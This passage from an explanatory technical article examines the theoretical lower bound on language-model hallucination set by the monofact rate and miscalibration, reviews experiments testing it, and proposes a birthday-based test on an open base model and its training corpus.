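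Even four templates give far fewer wordings than real text has, and varied wording helps a model learn a fact instead of memorising a string. The conditions that make $g$ easy to compute may therefore also make a model more likely to copy its training data, and a model that does so is less calibrated and hallucinates less.

### Facts supplied in a prompt

The first version of the study tested language models by prompting them instead of fine-tuning them. Miao and Kearns generated a million statements from a single template, about a meeting on a numbered day at which people debated a secret message from a cave. Each statement had six invented parts, including a ten-digit number, a name, a city, and a random 16-byte string for the message. They drew samples with different monofact rates, put over 1,000 statements at a time into a prompt for Google's Gemini, and counted any generated statement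 outside the million as a hallucination.

Over 100 rounds, when the frequencies followed a Pareto distribution, the monofact rate ranged from 10% to 90% and hallucination rose with it. With a normal distribution, the monofact rate stayed between 70% and 90% and had no relationship with hallucination.

The theorem covers any procedure that turns training data into a distribution over factoids, so reading statements from a prompt qualifies. These statements also fit the theorem's assumptions more closely than almost any real fact could. There are more than $10^{38}$ possible 16-byte strings, so no rule could help a model guess an unseen message.

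But this makes the hallucination rate hard to interpret. The random string is 22 characters long in the usual text encoding, and one wrong character makes the statement false. A model that copied each character correctly 99% of the time would get a fifth of the strings wrong. Statements that occur many times in the prompt may be easier to copy, in which case hallucination would rise with the monofact rate even if every false statement were a copying error. The experiment also compared hallucination with the monofact rate alone, so it doesn't test the calibration term.

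### Following trends instead of checking the inequality

Miao and Kearns vary one quantity and observe the effect on the others. They do not put the numbers into the inequality to check whether it holds, although $p$, the list of truths and the model's probabilities are all available.

One reason to do this is that the inequality has a lot of slack at this scale. The version of the bound that Miao and Kearns proved subtracts about 0.085 for 200 bins, in addition to the sampling term of 0.062. A model's hallucination rate could therefore be about 15 percentage points below the value of the leading terms without violating the bound.

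Passing the check would also prove little. A model that writes only falsehoods satisfies the bound at every monofact rate, and so does a model so miscalibrated that the bound is negative. Looking for a trend at least tests whether the monofact rate is related to how often models hallucinate.

However, the theorem doesn't predict this trend. If three models had monofact rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and all hallucinated 90% of the time, the bound would hold for each, but there would be no trend. Hallucination has to rise with the monofact rate only if the bound is nearly tight and miscalibration rises more slowly than the monofact rate. Similarly, extra miscalibration lowers the bound, which allows less hallucination but doesn't cause it. For example, a model that became miscalibrated by repeating false statements would hallucinate more.

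The size of the effects is less consistent than their direction. The coefficients that Miao and Kearns fitted to the relationship fluctuated across models. In the bound, the monofact rate has a coefficient of 1 and miscalibration a coefficient of −1, but the bound only sets a minimum hallucination rate, and a line fitted to points above that minimum can have almost any slope. The fluctuation is therefore consistent with the theorem, though it means that coefficients from one model can't be used to predict the hallucination rate of another.

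In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues write that follow-up experiments "largely" corroborate the relationship between hallucinations, the singleton rate and calibration. The experiments by Miao and Kearns do largely corroborate the direction of the effects, but they provide much weaker evidence about the size of those effects.

### From hallucinations to discoveries

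In the original theory, regularity means that a model can produce unseen truths only rarely and by luck. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that this isn't so in science. Chemists who know many compounds, for example, can make good guesses about others.

They therefore divide the unseen factoids into two groups. The frontier contains candidates that the training data make plausible but neither confirm nor rule out, each with a probability of being true between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. All other unseen factoids are as arbitrary as before. If the frontier candidates that a model writes have an average probability $\gamma$ of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations on the frontier is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This is one discovery per hallucination when $\gamma=0.5$, and one for every nine hallucinations when $\gamma=0.1$.

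Let $\rho$ be the share of the model's unseen output that falls outside the frontier. Leaving out the sparsity and sampling terms, the expected probability of a discovery lies between

$$\alpha(1-\rho)\bigl(\widehat{MF}-\mathrm{Mis}\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad\beta\bigl(\widehat{MF}+\mathrm{Mis}\bigr).$$

For example, with a monofact rate of 0.20, $\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\rho=0.5$, a calibrated model makes discoveries in 2% to 10% of its output. With a miscalibration of 0.10, the range widens to 1% to 15%. Because miscalibration raises the upper bound as well as reducing the lower one, the theory doesn't imply that a miscalibrated model makes fewer discoveries.

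The proof also requires that no bin contain both a seen fact and a frontier candidate. This rules out any model that assigns a new compound exactly the same probability as one from its training data, which a good model of chemistry might well do. Uzunoglu and colleagues also acknowledge that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are difficult to estimate in practice. In their experiments, they test whether discoveries become more common as the monofact rate rises, but they do not test the numerical limits.

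### Materials and DNA

In the materials task, a model receives a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of the crystal's geometry with the atoms' identities removed. It has to name the exact formula. In the genomics task, it receives a sequence of 200 DNA letters and has to find the single edit that produces a given change in activity in three cell types.

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, on data sets with monofact rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The models first learned to answer directly, from 10,000 examples for materials or 20,000 for DNA. They then learned from 4,000 examples with written reasoning, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produced with access to the correct answer. A model's answer counts as a discovery if it exactly matches the recorded answer to a test question.

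Discoveries increased with the monofact rate in both fields, for both models, and after both stages. The table shows how often at least one of 16 answers from gpt-oss-20b named the right material after the second stage.

| Monofact rate | With the crystal's geometry | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 1 | 27.8% | 20.6% |

The geometry makes the task easier but hardly affects the gain, which is 6.5 points with it and 6.7 points without it. The trend also held at low, medium and high reasoning effort at test time.

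The formula uses the probability for a single answer, but these percentages are success rates when the model has 16 chances. If every question were equally hard, a success rate of 21.3% would correspond to about 1.5% per answer, and 27.8% to about 2.0%. The true averages are higher because questions differ in difficulty, but how much higher depends on how the difficulty varies.

The definition of a monofact also doesn't match the definition of a discovery. In the materials data, a monofact is a chemical system, meaning a set of elements, that appears in only one training example. Water and hydrogen peroxide both belong to the system of hydrogen and oxygen, so a data set can have a monofact rate of zero even if every formula in it appears only once. In the DNA data, a sequence is a monofact if no other example overlaps with it on more than 150 letters. This overlap isn't transitive, so it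 can't divide the sequences into separate factoids.

How the training sets were built is a bigger problem for the theory. Miao and Kearns changed $p$ and drew from it at random, so their monofact rates estimate a real missing mass. Uzunoglu and colleagues built each training set to contain a chosen share of monofacts, so a higher monofact rate can go with a lower missing mass. Suppose a database has 50,000 equally common chemical systems. A training set of 10,000 examples with a monofact rate of 1 covers 10,000 systems and leaves 80% of the database unseen. A set of the same size in which 5,000 systems appear twice each has a monofact rate of 0 and leaves 90% unseen.

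The models may still have learned something from these rates. A model learns only from its training set, and if every example there introduces a new system, the model may come to propose new things. On held-out materials from the same database snapshot as the training data, the share of unseen formulas in gpt-oss-20b's answers rose with the monofact rate, as did both discoveries and hallucinations.

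On the main test set, which consists of materials added to the database later, hallucinations became less common as the monofact rate rose. Between 98% and 99% of the answers were unseen formulas at every monofact rate, so that share could hardly increase, and more of those formulas were correct at higher rates. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the change in the data. The mix of elements in the later materials was about 13 times as far from the training data as the mix in the held-out materials, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. Testing only on new facts can therefore reverse the relationship between monofacts and hallucinations expected from the original bound.

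### More passes over the same data

To study calibration, Uzunoglu and colleagues reran the second stage of training on materials with three or five passes over the data instead of one. Like repeating the film records, this does not change the monofact rate of the original data.

After one pass, calibration error was about the same at all monofact rates, and discoveries increased with the monofact rate. After three or five passes, calibration error increased with the monofact rate, and the number of discoveries stayed roughly the same. The extra passes produced more discoveries at low monofact rates, but a single pass produced more at high rates, where calibration error had grown most.

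Uzunoglu and colleagues read this as support for the theory, in which miscalibration is subtracted from the monofact rate. But they measured ordinary expected calibration error on the test set, taking the model's confidence from 16 answers to each question. Their theorems instead use miscalibration as Kalai and Vempala define it, for a model that writes without a prompt.

Calibration error and the theorem's miscalibration can differ greatly here. If a model gives one formula in 12 of its 16 answers to each of many questions, its confidence is 75%. If that formula is right for a quarter of the questions, these answers have a calibration error of 0.50. Their effect on miscalibration depends on how often such formulas occur in the source of the training data. None of the test materials appear in the 2024 snapshot that supplied the training examples. If that snapshot is the source, their frequency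 is zero, and even the correct answers are hallucinations by the theorem's definition. The theory makes sense only if both snapshots come from a wider distribution of materials, whose frequencies nobody has measured.

Overfitting could also produce the whole pattern. A model that has seen the same examples five times may become overconfident in familiar formulas, which would raise its calibration error and make it produce fewer new ideas. Part of the loss in discoveries could come from the answers being more alike, since 16 similar guesses are less likely to include the right one. Similarity can't be the only cause, because the relationship also disappeared when the model gave a single answer.

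### Monofacts or something that comes with them

Uzunoglu and colleagues used training sets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 chemical systems, and varied the monofact rate from 0 to 0.4. Discoveries increased with the monofact rate. A data set with more monofacts is usually more varied, but the number of different systems can't fully explain the gains, because it was the same in every set.

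Fixing that number changes how often the other systems appear. At a monofact rate of 0, each system appears twice. At 0.4, 4,000 systems appear once and the other 1,000 share 6,000 examples, or six each. The model therefore sees many more examples of some systems, and may learn from them how formulas vary when the elements stay the same. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of the monofacts.

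In the last experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues mixed the two fields. They kept the materials data at a monofact rate of 1, added 4,000 DNA examples, and varied the monofact rate of the DNA data. The models generally discovered more materials as that rate rose, though not at every step. Models trained only on DNA discovered far fewer materials, and the monofact rate no longer affected how many.

The missing-mass argument doesn't explain the result with mixed data. In the version of the bound for several types of fact, each type has its own monofact rate, and the number of DNA sequences that appear once doesn't indicate how many materials remain unseen. More likely, varied examples of any kind reduce how much a model memorises. If so, the same effect could explain some of the increase within a single field, where it would be easy to mistake for an effect of the missing mass.

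## Testing the bound on a large pretrained model

Testing the hallucination bound on a large pretrained model would show whether the theorem's idealised assumptions fit real text. It couldn't disprove the bound, because the bound is a theorem. If measurements contradicted it, either the measurements would be wrong or the training data wouldn't meet the assumptions. A bound that holds with 99% probability can also fail by chance up to 1% of the time.

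### When a result counts against the bound

Suppose a quarter of the training examples state a fact that appears nowhere else, and the model hallucinates 10% of the time. Ignoring the small terms, the bound holds if miscalibration is at least 0.15. If nobody has measured miscalibration, we can always suppose it is this large. Even a model that never hallucinates would satisfy the bound if its miscalibration were 0.25. Without an independent upper limit on miscalibration, we can't use any hallucination rate to refute the bound.

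If a separate measurement showed that miscalibration was at most 0.05, the floor on the hallucination rate would be 20%, and a rate of 10% would contradict the bound. A low calibration error on trivia questions can't establish that limit on miscalibration, because a model can be perfectly calibrated on questions and still have a miscalibration of nearly 1 when it writes freely.

High hallucination rates can't contradict the bound either, because it only sets a minimum. A calibrated model that gives every factoid the same probability has a hallucination rate far above the missing mass, although Das and Srivastava summarise the theorem as implying that the two are approximately equal for a calibrated model.

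A contradiction wouldn't show which assumption had failed. The model might be able to guess unseen facts from patterns, which would violate the regularity assumption, or the training documents might not be independent draws. The search might also have missed some repeated facts, making the true monofact rate lower than the measured one. False statements in the training data are a less likely cause, since Kalai and Vempala expect them to raise the hallucination rate.

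A test on a large corpus also can't use the version of the bound that omits the condition on expected frequencies. For three billion documents and 99% confidence, that version gives no floor unless false factoids outnumber facts by more than 900 billion to one.

### Counting monofacts in trillions of tokens

The monofact rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. In the earlier hypothetical data set of a million examples, 200,000 of the 300,000 distinct facts appeared once, so the monofact rate was 0.20 even though two thirds of the facts were monofacts. The two shares are easy to confuse. Kalai and colleagues' introduction gives the example of 20% of birthday facts appearing once, while their theorem divides by the number of training examples.

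The rate is a share of examples, so a random sample is enough to estimate it. Researchers can draw 10,000 examples from the corpus and count how many state a fact that occurs nowhere else in it. If the true rate is 0.25, the standard error is about 0.004. This method requires searching the whole corpus for each sampled fact, but it doesn't require extracting every fact in the corpus.

Search tools for open corpora make this possible. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes one that keeps a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to one another in this list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. Each step of the search halves the remaining list, so 42 or 43 steps are enough for 4.6 trillion tokens. On RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. In *Infini-gram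 mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a compressed version whose index is 44% the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on a single machine.

These tools count strings, but a birthday can be worded in many ways. Counting the places where a person's name occurs near the date would allow for this, but it can miss documents. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the page that documents public access to the tool, the two can be at most 1,000 tokens apart. If one search term is very common, the tool checks only a random subset of the documents that contain it, 50,000 by default. "7 November" is very common and most names are rare, so the subset may miss the only document that contains both, and the tool then returns a count of zero.

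Variations in spelling also make counting harder. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used the tool to count how often diagnoses and symptoms appear together, notes that capital letters and leading spaces change the counts, and that a search can combine at most four alternatives in one clause. A single date can exceed that limit, since it can be written as "7 November", "November 7", "Nov. 7", "7th of November" or "7/11".

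It is safer to search for the name alone and have a language model read the matching documents. The model can stop once it finds the person's birthday stated a second time, because the fact then can't be a monofact.

The likely errors push the measured rate in different directions:

| Error | Measured monofact rate | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| The search misses a repeat in other words | too high | can create a false contradiction |
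| The measurer divides by distinct facts instead of examples | too high | can create a false contradiction |
| The search treats two people with the same name as one | too low | can hide a real contradiction |
| A name and a date appear together, but the text doesn't state a birthday | too low | can hide a real contradiction |
| The measurer starts from a list of famous people | usually too low | can hide a real contradiction |

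For example, if three documents state the same birthday in three different ways and the measurer counts each wording as a separate fact, the corpus seems to contain three monofacts when it contains none.

Both kinds of search error are common. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labelled every mention of a person, place or other entity in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team". Searches using these labels found more correct passages than string searches did for 66 to 80% of the entities, depending on the type of string search. String searches also returned wrong passages, such as ones about the city of Buffalo when the target was the football team. As the number of results grew, the share of correct ones stayed above 97% with the labels, but fell to 84% for an exact search on the full name and to 27% for a search that ignored capitals and included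 other names for the same entity.

Labelling a whole pretraining corpus in this way would take a lot of computation. Gottesman and colleagues needed eight graphics processors for five days to label 3.6 billion tokens. At that rate, labelling 4.6 trillion tokens would take 1,000 processors about 51 days. Web pages also lack Wikipedia's links, which were the most valuable source of labels. But someone who samples 10,000 facts only has to resolve the names in the documents that the search returns.

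### What researchers have counted so far

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured the monofact rate, miscalibration and hallucination rate together for a model pretrained on ordinary text. Miao and Kearns used controlled data. Uzunoglu and colleagues did too, and they leave for future work how the monofact rate changes from pretraining to later training.

Several studies have counted facts in real corpora for other purposes. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, and counts the documents in the Dolma corpus that mention both the subject and the answer. It then tests OLMo-7B, an open model trained on that corpus, on each fact in 12 languages. At a late checkpoint, after about 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency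 and the chance of a correct answer was 0.93. In English, the best simple rule was to predict a correct answer if at least 108 documents mentioned the pair, which was right 82% of the time.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, published counts of how often each fact in a test set appears in English Wikipedia. They counted a match whenever a sentence contained both the fact's subject and its object. This includes sentences that mention both without stating the fact, and it misses facts spread over two sentences. Their eight small models were right on 79 to 89% of the facts with at least 1,024 matches, but on 26 to 33% of the rest.

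Neither set of counts gives a monofact rate, because the researchers counted only facts from fixed lists. If 5% of the facts on a list have a count of one, we can't infer what share of the statements in the corpus appear only once. The lists also leave out most of the people whose birthdays appear in a single obituary.

Other studies use rougher measures of frequency. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) compares hallucination with the counts of short token sequences in RedPajama. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) finds that models less often invent authors for academic papers that have more citations. It uses citation counts to estimate how common a paper is in the training data, and checks them against web search results and the frequency of titles in a corpus.

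All of this supports the view that models are worse at rare facts, but it doesn't test the bound, which implies nothing about how recall rises with frequency. The bound would still apply to a model that remembered every fact perfectly after seeing it once, even though that model's recall wouldn't rise with frequency among the facts it had seen.

### A test with birthdays

Birthdays are probably the easiest real facts to test. The bound for prompts that Kalai and colleagues proved in 2025 still works with only 365 wrong dates for each right one. It uses δ, the gap at a single probability threshold, instead of full miscalibration.

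The tester needs an open base model and its training documents. One candidate is the 7- or 32-billion-parameter base model in *Olmo 3* (2025), whose main training stage used an open corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens. A second stage adds general-knowledge questions and instruction-following data, so a version from before that stage would be better. The infini-gram service already indexes the data for the earlier Olmo 2, which contains about 3.1 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The small models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on their labelled Wikipedia would suit a pilot.

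The test also needs fresh text from the same source as the training data. If the developer publishes the order in which the model read its documents, and that order is random, the test can use a copy of the model saved shortly before pretraining ends. That copy has read, say, 99% of the documents, and the other 1% are fresh. The theorem applies to any learning procedure, so an unfinished model can be tested.

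The test would then run as follows:

1. Draw random documents from the read and the unread part. Extract every birthday they state, as a person and a date in the form DD-MM. If a document says that someone's birthday isn't known, record "unknown".
2. For 10,000 birthdays from the read part, search that part for another statement of the same person's birthday. The share with none, multiplied by the share of all the recorded answers that give a date, is the singleton rate.
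3. Draw 10,000 answers from the unread part and ask the model for each person's birthday in the same format. Compute the probability of "unknown" and of all 366 dates, and rescale these 367 probabilities to add up to 1.
4. Average the total probability that the model gives to wrong dates. This is the hallucination rate.
5. Estimate δ from the same probabilities, and check whether the hallucination rate is above the floor.

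For 10,000 people, step 3 requires computing the probabilities of about 3.7 million very short strings. No one has to sample answers or judge their meaning.

The unread sample must include people whose birthdays the model has also read elsewhere. If it contained only new people, the singleton rate would no longer apply to the questions in the test. The model must also be allowed to answer "unknown". Otherwise, it would have to choose a date for everyone and would get almost every unseen birthday wrong. Its hallucination rate could then hardly fall below the missing mass, so the test would provide no information about calibration.

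There are 365 wrong dates for each person, so the threshold is 1/365. For person $i$, let $G_i$ be the total probability of all the answers to which the model gives more than 1/365, and let $I_i$ be 1 if the answer in the unread document is one of them and 0 otherwise. For $m$ people, the estimate is

$$\hat\delta=\left|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(G_i-I_i\bigr)\right|.$$

With 10,000 people drawn independently, its standard error is at most 0.01.

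### Three invented results

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one document in 300 states a birthday, so the model has read about 10 million birthdays. Suppose also that the singleton rate is 0.25. The term for wrong dates is 2/365, or about 0.005, and the sampling term is 0.042. The hallucination rate should then be at least $0.20-\delta$.

Of the 10,000 people in the unread sample, 7,500 have a birthday that the model has read elsewhere. The model gives the correct date a probability of 97% for each of them and divides the other 3% equally among the wrong dates. For simplicity, all the unread documents give a date. The three possible models differ only in how they treat the remaining 2,500 people:

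- The guessing model gives all 366 dates the same probability.
- The cautious model gives "unknown" a probability of 70% and divides the rest equally among the dates.
- The informed model knows the birthdays of 2,000 of these people as well as it knows the others, and guesses the remaining 500.

| | Guessing | Cautious | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| δ | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
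| Floor from the bound | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Hallucination rate | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Fits the bound? | yes | yes | no |

For the cautious model, "unknown" is the only answer above the threshold for an unseen person, so $G_i$ is 0.70. The document gives a date, so $I_i$ is 0. For the other people, $G_i$ is 0.97 and $I_i$ is 1. δ is therefore $|0.25\times0.70-0.75\times0.03|$, or about 0.15.

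The cautious and informed models hallucinate about equally often, so δ is needed to tell that only one of them contradicts the bound. The cautious model avoids false dates by answering "unknown" far more often than that answer appears in real text. The informed model gives correct dates that, according to the search, were not in its training data.

The tester should then look for the 2,000 surprising birthdays in the read documents. If the search missed mentions such as "she turned 40 on New Year's Day", the true singleton rate may be closer to 0.05, which would remove the contradiction. If there are no such mentions, the model got the dates some other way, and birthdays aren't as arbitrary as the theorem assumes.

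The tester can also directly check the assumption that unseen birthdays are arbitrary. If they are, the model's average probability for the correct date can't be much above 1/366 for unseen people. A small excess wouldn't be surprising, since someone called Noel is more likely to be born in December, and some records use 1 January when the real date is unknown.

The unread documents provide a second check. By the Good-Turing argument, the share of unread answers that give a date for an unseen person should be close to the singleton rate. A large difference would suggest that the documents aren't independent draws. This check can't detect missed mentions, because they raise both numbers.

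The guessing model would provide the weakest support for the theory. Its hallucination rate is above the singleton rate, so the bound would hold for any δ, and the result would mainly confirm that birthdays are hard to guess. The cautious model would be better evidence, because its hallucination rate is below the singleton rate and δ is large enough to allow this.

### What the test would leave open

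The floor depends heavily on how often documents state a birthday. If only one in 10,000 did, 3.1 billion documents would contain about 310,000 birthdays, and the sampling term would be 0.20. The floor would then be below 0.05 even if δ were zero, and a contradiction would be very hard to find. A tester should estimate this frequency first.

Web pages that list many birthdays are another difficulty because their statements aren't independent, so the theorem's sampling term doesn't strictly cover them. Keeping only one birthday from each page would be worse, because the model was trained on the others too and would appear to reproduce facts it had never seen. The tester can at least report how much the results change without such pages.

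Real text also contains wrong dates. If a person appears in only one document, the tester may have no other source to check and would then have to accept that document's date as true.

The result would apply only to one kind of fact and one prompt. A different prompt might make "unknown" more or less likely, so the tester should try several and report how much δ changes. The test uses people named in real text, so it wouldn't show whether the model writes about the same people without a prompt. It also wouldn't measure the full miscalibration in the original theorem, or test the theory on facts with no standard format, such as what someone ate for lunch.

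### Why public assistants are poor subjects

Kalai and colleagues asked the DeepSeek-V3 assistant for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. These are clear hallucinations, but they don't test the bound, because an outsider doesn't know how often his birthday appears in the training data or how large δ is.

The training data of most leading models aren't public (*Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data*, 2025). An open corpus can serve as a substitute, but a birthday that appears once in that corpus may appear ten times in the model's training data, or not at all. Many assistants also don't reveal the probabilities needed to estimate δ, and some search the web before they answer.

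Even with full access, an assistant would be hard to use as a test of the theory, because training after the base stage often changes calibration and can teach a model to decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case, a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, which is consistent with the bound because the system's δ is large. If a company reports that its assistant rarely invents birthdays, that may be consistent with the bound for the same reason.

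### Questions for judging a claimed test

A reader can ask the following about any paper that claims to confirm or refute the bound:

- Did the researchers measure miscalibration or δ separately, or infer it from the monofact and hallucination rates?
- Did they measure it on text that the model hadn't trained on, and for the same kind of fact?
- Did they count monofacts in the model's own training data and divide by the number of examples?
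- How many repeated facts did their search miss, and how many different facts did it merge?
- Was the floor above zero after they subtracted every term in the bound?
- Could the model decline to answer, and was it a base model or an assistant?
- If they found a contradiction, did they check whether the model could have guessed the unseen facts?
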